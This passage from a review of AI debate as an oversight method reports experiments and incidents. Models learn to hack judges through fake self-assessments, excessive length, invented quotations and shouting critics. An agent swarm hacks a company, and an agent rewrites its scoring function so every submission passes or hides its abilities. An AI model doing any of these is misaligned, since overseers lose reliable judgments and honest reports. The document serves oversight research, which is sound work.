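P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

with γ = 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is a preference of 80% for the first. If the scores are 51% and 50%, the target is 52%, so near-ties teach the model very little. The correct answers played no part in the reward.

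Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

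To find out why debate did better, the researchers added two stronger forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over all of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants together | 75% |
| Two debaters, who can reply to each other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point difference between consultancy and debate. Replying to the opponent accounts for at most two, and perhaps less, because the last two rows also compare models with different training. In one published debate between fully trained models, about why a family is travelling together, both debaters begin their second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words.

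The debaters mainly learned to use more evidence. By the end of training, they quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of what they quoted was repeated from the first. The debaters' skills also carried over to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants learned apparently worked only on the judge they trained with.

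A longer search for persuasive strategies might give worse results. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and evolved its instructions over 20 generations, keeping the ones that won hidden-story debates. In the run they chart, which used only ten questions, strategies that won more also made the judge more accurate. In another run, instructions that called for rational argument led for most of the generations, but ones that called for deception overtook them in the last two. This was a single run with a small model, so it only justifies testing longer training.

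### Mathematics before a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the main training experiment on a capability gap. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and saw the whole problem. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

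One copy of the model, the solver, writes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, criticises it. The judge reads both and makes eight independent decisions about whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Rewards from both roles are used to train the same model. Nobody assigns the solver an answer, so the experiment can measure whether debate improves the answers.

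| Reward in training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% | Holds steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point gain is small, and the 77.3% comes from a single run. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. On tasks with no answer key, nobody can see accuracy start to fall, so a developer who trains on approval alone will not know when to stop.

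They tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 20 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.34 because it rejects only a third of the incorrect solutions.

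Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add passages written as if someone else were assessing its work. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such a passage. Meanwhile, the judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts.

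Some of the delay may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players also suggest that both had stopped improving well before training ended, without the solver's accuracy collapsing.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one merely instructed to do so.

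### Critics that hack the judge

In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently treated length as a sign of quality. Limiting criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words solved this, although even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues now expect debate training to produce judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

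In hidden-text experiments, length limits keep the debaters from revealing the whole text. In the mathematics debates, where the judge already has all the material, the limits stop the debaters from overwhelming the judge.

Even with the limit, the critic was not reliably honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything, because training rewarded only rejections. In the accompanying blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer. They are less comfortable with how it lied, which included writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

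The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the criticism in a further round raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one critic. The extra round had made no difference with the normal judge. This is some of the better evidence that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge. However, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solver's work, and the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

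Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at about the same time and saw much worse hacking. Their solver, too, became more accurate at mathematics, but their critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were correct. The judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. The Qwen model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems, so they had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their critic was rewarded only for rejections and had the last word, which may well have caused the hacking. But this cannot explain why the two experiments differed, because the critic in Google DeepMind's main debates was also rewarded only for rejections and had the last word. The length of the critic's arguments seems a better explanation. A critic with 768 tokens can write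 several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's critic also came to dominate the debates when it had no word limit.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training compares solutions to the same problem. As an invented example, suppose a hostile critic leaves the judge approving 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions are still approved three times as often, so the solver still learns to produce them. If a persuasive solver instead gets 95% of its correct solutions and 94% of its wrong ones approved, it learns almost nothing about mathematics from the reward. A judge that rejects too much can therefore train a solver better than one that approves too much, at least until it rejects everything.

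### Selection in place of training

Because training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker judge scored every exchange. The researchers could imitate a better-trained solver by favouring the solutions that scored highest, and a better-trained critic by favouring the criticisms that left the solution with the lowest score.

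Each best-of-10 selection makes its ten draws from this pool, with replacement. In a pool of N items ranked from worst to best, the item at rank k has a chance of

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being the best of n draws. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top item's chance is 18%, up from 2% with a single draw. The same pool can therefore show the effect of any amount of selection on either side, but at a cost of roughly $500 per problem the group tested only 28 problems.

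On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply helped further. On formal proofs, the critic helped but the reply hurt. Selecting better criticisms made almost no difference on any of the tasks. In a follow-up, the benefit came mostly from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms, and little came from finding the most damaging one.

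This conflicts with early results at Google DeepMind, where runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. Selection works on each problem separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on every problem, as a solver in training can. Such a solver might also learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of selection, and also that its judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning.

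One of its examples shows that selection can reward a criticism that convinces the judge but contains a mistake. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. The winning criticism tried the formula on a centre with two branches of length one, and gave the correct answer as 4 and the formula's result as 6. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. The answer is actually 5, because the first move from the centre reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The formula was still wrong, so the judge's verdict was right.

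A program could have checked that figure. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) builds such a check into the reward. Its critic names one test that it predicts the answer will fail, and earns a reward only if an outside validator confirms the failure. Under this rule, critics trained alongside the solver did better than fixed critics on both factual writing and code. The validator checks criticisms much as quotation-checking software checks quotations, but the method only works on tasks for which someone can build a validator.

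### The judge's ability and the size of the gap

When Google DeepMind weakened its judge, it also widened the gap between the judge and the solver, and either change could be what speeds up hacking. If the gap is the cause, a judge that is safe today will become unsafe as the systems it supervises improve. A good enough judge might remain safe if the cause is instead the judge's own lack of ability.

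Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tried to separate them by training two small models on school mathematics against several judges, with no debate. Wang measured how much of the judge's remaining resistance each model overcame:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and FPR is the share that it accepts later. One judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers to 86%, so h was about 0.8. A judge from the same family with 7 billion went from 16% to 47%, so h was about 0.37.

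Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69). The speed of hacking did not track the gap between judge and model in the two comparisons Wang chose in advance. In one, the judge with the larger lead over its model was hacked 3.5 times sooner. Judges of similar size also varied widely, with those of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ending with h between 0.37 and 0.85.

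Almost all of these judges were stronger than the models they judged, the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. The one smaller judge solved problems about as well as its model. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. The results are a reason to report a judge's own ability alongside the gap, but they don't show what happens when the judge is much weaker than the model.

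When Wang's judges were fooled, it was mostly by ordinary mistakes. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was correct until the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. A critic would only have had to point out that sum to expose the error.

### What deception can gain

When the judge can't read the text, a debater can gain by leaving out a line that hurts their case or by quoting a real line misleadingly. Inventing a line gains much less, because the software will not verify it. Both of the other tactics depend heavily on the particular story, so a misleading quotation about one family's travels is useless in a debate about another story. Training can make both debaters better at finding relevant lines, which tends to favour the correct answer because the story usually supports it.

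A judge who reasons poorly may have the same weakness on every question. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the skill of pleasing the judge still carried over well to new problems, while the mathematics learned from correct answers did so less well. They suggest that a judge's errors vary less from question to question than the skills needed to solve the problems. A solver that finds one such error can use it thousands of times to get wrong answers approved, and a critic can use it to get right ones rejected.

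The invented quotations in the mathematics debates show the difference. The weakened judge had the solution in front of it and could have looked for the quoted words, but often did not. Software could easily have checked the quotations for it, but could not have checked whether each step in the solution followed from the one before.

Hiding a text does not remove the judge's other weaknesses. The consultants in the hidden-story experiment seem to have exploited some, since their methods worked less well on a second judge. The debaters may have avoided this because they faced an opponent, or because a small model with two rounds of training was unlikely to outwit GPT-4-Turbo. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the debaters became more capable than their judge and were trained much more heavily, so hidden text is only one of several possible reasons for the difference in hacking. Neither team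 trained the same debaters against the same judge with the text hidden in one run and visible in another. Arnesen and colleagues caution that access to a text "may not be the best proxy" for a gap in reasoning ability.

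## What a knowledge gap can and cannot stand in for

An experimenter can make a judge weaker than the debaters by hiding information from a capable judge, or by choosing a less capable judge and hiding nothing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compare these methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and find faults in both. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and debate is the supervision method they plan to work on most.

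Shah and colleagues want a person's feedback on an AI system's output to be as good as it would be if the person understood every reason behind the output and could reflect on it without limit. Hiding a text from the judge takes away the reasons but not the judge's ability to think about them. It also makes the reasons definite. In the debate about the Russian spy, all the evidence for either answer was in a story that the experimenter could look up. But Shah and colleagues expect superhuman systems to be better than their judges at reasoning and persuasion too, and hiding a text does not reproduce that advantage.

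Using a weaker model as the judge reproduces more of the capability gap than a knowledge gap alone does. However, the weaker model may reason so poorly about the arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise, and so a bad training signal. The gap between two language models may also be unlike the gap between a person and a superhuman system. Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that this is a real problem, because similar debates made people more accurate but made a small model much less accurate.

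Another option is to use judges who lack a skill. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rein in which language models debated code before judges who had never programmed, with mostly negative results. Those judges were in much the same position as Erin with the ledger.

### The case for hiding a text

Shah and colleagues point out that human judges reason well but have limited patience and attention. A person who has not read a story is a fairly good model of such a judge. A small language model is a worse one, because it never gets bored but may be unable to follow the argument. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reading tests became a common substitute because other kinds of repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to design.

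Hiding the text also lets the experimenter adjust the size of the knowledge gap. The same judge could see none of the story, a quarter of it or half of it, and the experimenter could measure how much debate helps each time.

Nobody can adjust a capability gap as precisely as a knowledge gap, or even measure it well. Carro and colleagues chose a debater, Claude Opus 4.5, that outranks their model judges on public leaderboards. An advantage of this gap is that it covers many abilities at once, including persuasion. They suggest that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. In their experiments, debate helped GPT-5.2 but not the small open models, which may have been too weak, or Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close to the debater. But GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been even closer to the debater, and the two judges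 were about equally accurate before the debates. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

### What a verified quotation guarantees

The main objection to hidden texts, apart from the abilities they leave out, concerns the quotations. When software verifies a quotation, the judge learns that the words appear in the text. If the text is fiction, the judge usually also learns that the words are true, because there are no facts outside the story to contradict them. If the narrator describes Pashkov leaving an invoice in a stolen car, he left it there. Narrators seldom lie, though characters can, as Dan did about the time machine factory.

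A verified quote from a real document shows only that the document contains those words. An accurately quoted line from a company's accounts may still be false, and one from a scientific paper may describe a fabricated result.

Some real tasks offer evidence as firm as a quotation from a story. Software can run a program, repeat a calculation or check a proof in Lean. No comparable check exists for a claim that a new drug will still look safe in ten years, or that a business plan will fail. A judge has to weigh such claims on their merits, which the judges in hidden-text experiments could often avoid doing. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge did best when it saw quotations without arguments.

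### Feature by feature

How well a knowledge gap substitutes for a capability gap depends on which of the judge's difficulties it is meant to imitate. In this table, "flatters" means that the substitution makes debate look more useful than it would be to a real supervisor, and "handicaps" means that it makes debate look less useful.

| Difficulty | Does hiding a text reproduce it? | Effect on debate's results |
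|---|---|---|
| Debaters show only the evidence that suits them | Yes | Flatters, because the opponent can easily find what is missing |
| There is too much to read | Mostly | Flatters the gain, but may lower the final accuracy |
| The answer depends on a long chain of reasoning | Rarely | Hides debate's worst failures and also its main advantage |
| The judge does not know the concepts | Only if the text is technical | Flatters |
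| Debaters can exploit the judge's biases | Partly | Mostly flatters |
| Showing the judge the material would close the gap | Always | Flatters |

The design is best at imitating selective use of evidence. As in a real dispute over a document, a dishonest adviser leaves out the damaging line and an opponent supplies it. But the opponent's job is easier here than it would often be in practice, because a typical story is only about 6,300 tokens long and both debaters have all of it.

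It is less clear whether hiding the story from the judge can stand in for limited reading time. A supervisor who is short of time can still skim the material or read the lines around a quotation. A judge who can't see the story can do neither, which probably makes the judge less accurate. But without a debate that judge can only guess, so debate has far more room to help than it had with the hurried judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. Reporting only the gain over the judge-alone baseline will therefore make debate look more useful than it would be to someone who can skim.

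A question that a few lines of a story can settle doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, so it leaves little room for obfuscated arguments. In an online discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered in various ways to detect these arguments. He hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to expose the problem.

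Debate should have its largest advantage over simple human ratings when the space of possible outputs is large and complex, which is hardly the case when the debate is about a short story. Shah and colleagues say that choosing a task is difficult because ordinary ratings already work well if it is too simple, and current systems can't do it well enough for training to get started if it is too complex. Kenton and colleagues say that hidden information limits how fully an experiment can test the advantages that theory predicts.

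Experiments that hide a story from the judge hardly test how judges handle unfamiliar concepts, since every judge knows what a spy and an invoice are. An experimenter could hide a technical text, such as a pharmacology paper, from judges with no scientific training. The experiment would then need a full-access baseline, in which such judges can read the paper. If they scored only 60% with the paper in front of them, hiding it would explain little of their difficulty.

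Shah and colleagues list several biases that could affect people who rate AI outputs, such as a tendency to agree, a preference for whatever they saw first or last, and a preference for views like their own. Raters may also favour longer answers, especially when they are tired or find the content hard to assess. A story about invented people removes most biases about the subject, because the judge has no view to defend. It leaves the biases about presentation and may strengthen them, because a judge who cannot check the content has fewer other ways to assess an answer.

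The experiments by Carro and colleagues show what can happen when the judge does have a view. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, some were told to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. After reading a debate, the judges with the true belief went from 91.2% right to 97.1%, while those with the false belief went from 10.9% to 3.9%. The debate moved both groups further towards what they already believed. Most of the other large models did not respond this way when judging alone, and a judge told to hold a belief is an imperfect substitute for a person who really holds it. Still, a hidden-story experiment could not have revealed this effect.

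The last row of the table describes the most basic difference. The gap in a hidden-text experiment can always be closed by giving the judge the text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak judge does best to use information directly instead of having it "filtered through oversight". The rules of the experiment forbid giving the judge the text, but the judge would be able to find the answer by reading it.

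This remedy may not work for some of an AI system's reasons. Shah and colleagues point out that a system may act on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts that have no short description in words. They say AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any person's. A debater with that kind of knowledge might be right about a protein but have nothing to quote to the judge.

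### Whether the 2018 reasons still hold

Irving and colleagues hid information from the judge because few AI systems at the time could outdo a human judge and machines could not yet debate in natural language. Machines can now debate in natural language, and many AI systems can outdo a human judge.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated how strongly they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000.

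| Persuader | AI's lead, in percentage points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached elite debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead but did not remove it.

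The last row shows where the AI's lead came from. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared. They conclude that AI persuades better mainly because it supplies more information more quickly.

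A good part of AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from having more facts available, so a knowledge gap may capture some of the persuasive ability that critics say it leaves out. This advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). A judge who lacks information may therefore be easier for an AI to persuade, so a knowledge gap and a capability gap can make each other worse.

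In the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, no argument could exceed 150 words. This limit had other purposes, but it probably also removed much of the advantage that a current model has over a person. The results could still be realistic, because a developer who used debate could impose the same limit, but they provide little evidence about debates without one.

The persuasion experiments are not evidence that a model can win a debate for a false answer, because the AI had no opponent and the policy positions had no official right answer. They do show that a lack of fluent debaters is no longer a reason to avoid harder tests.

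Models now also do very well on hard problems with definite answers. Shah and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI systems could produce answers to GPQA's science questions that even experts found difficult to understand. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that frontier models score close to full marks on leading physics benchmarks once experts regrade the answers.

The regrading mattered because the experts found errors in all six benchmarks they audited. These errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited, and in many cases the model's solution was correct and the official one was wrong.

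In 2018 it was hard to find debaters who could outdo the judge. Now it is harder to find a reliable answer key for the questions on which they do. A wrong key is particularly damaging in a debate experiment because the experimenter then assigns the false answer to the supposedly honest debater. If the judge correctly rejects that answer, the experimenter records the judge's decision as a mistake.

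Suppose that the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, that the true answer is the other option on those questions, and that the judge is right with probability a on every question. The judge's measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If e is 10%, a judge who is always right scores 90%, one who is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one who is right 85% of the time scores 78%. A real difference of ten points between two methods therefore appears as eight. The distortion could be worse if the key's errors are ones people find tempting, since a judge who makes the same errors would get credit for them.

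Story questions have doubtful answers too, but any reader can investigate one by spending half an hour with the story. Checking a hard physics solution takes an expert, who may need help from the kind of system the experiment is supposed to supervise. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts checked the 100 pairs of statements in their experiments.

The best reason to hide a text from the judge today is therefore that the experimenter can trust the answers. Programming problems and formal proofs are an alternative, because software can check the judge's verdicts however good the debaters are. But a developer with such software does not need debate to supervise those tasks, so the results matter only if they carry over to tasks that software cannot check.

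### When the missing information is real

The other reason Irving and colleagues gave in 2018 was that some questions involve more material than anyone can look through. This has become a practical problem for people who investigate AI agents.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each one and more than 30 working years for them all.

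METR's small team had AI agents read the transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000. The team warned in its report that these AI analysts were often unreliable and may have made errors nobody caught, and that it had no protection against deceptive ones. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

In an example from Semafor, one AI analyst failed to say clearly that an attacker's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were plotting.

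The investigators were in much the same position as the judge in a hidden-text experiment. They lacked information, not intelligence, and the answer was in a text that the AI analysts had read and they had not. Software can also confirm that a quoted line appears in a log. The second analyst gave its own opinion but apparently had no reason to dispute the first analyst's lenient view. In a debate, one side would have had a reason to quote a few lines that showed what the board was.

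The hidden-story experiments still don't match this case exactly. A verified line from a log proves only that an agent wrote it, and what the agent wrote may be false. The opposing debater would have to search millions of tokens for the decisive line, and could miss it far more easily than in a short story. But the investigators could open any transcript and read the text around a quotation, which the judge of a hidden story cannot do.

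Hall and Thompson also tested how well AI auditors detect misconduct in transcripts that METR's reviewers had already labelled. In one transcript, a model changed the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. When the auditors were set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all cheating of this kind and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its true abilities. Hall and Thompson consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not good enough when catching nearly every case is very important.

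Suppose agents hid their abilities in 13 of 1,300 transcripts. The auditors would flag about 10 of these, along with about 64 harmless ones. People could not read all 74 transcripts in full, but they could judge 74 short debates, each about whether an agent had done a particular thing. The debates would not recover the three cases that the auditors missed.

Shah and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which an AI system writes a contract of several thousand pages that even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second system points to a flaw in a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether it is a real flaw. This works if the flaw is visible in those lines. If it comes from how several distant clauses interact, the person may be no better off than the juror who read the contract twice and still could not follow it.

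Sometimes an AI system has information that nobody can quote. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a robot or software agent that has inspected a situation its supervisor cannot assess directly. The agent knows how good its proposed action is, but only the supervisor knows what she wants. In some cases the agent knows the action would do harm, and shutting the agent down would help, but the supervisor trusts her earlier expectations and does not step in. Tong attributes this avoidable harm to the two having no credible way to communicate about oversight.

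Verified quotations give debaters in hidden-text experiments a credible way to pass information to the judge. The knowledge gap in these experiments also runs in only one direction, since the judge knows nothing relevant that the debaters don't. Real users do know relevant things that debaters don't. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that debaters need to understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and that people may ask for something other than what they want. In the vacation debate, Alice could have read every travel guide and still not known that the user hates the cold.
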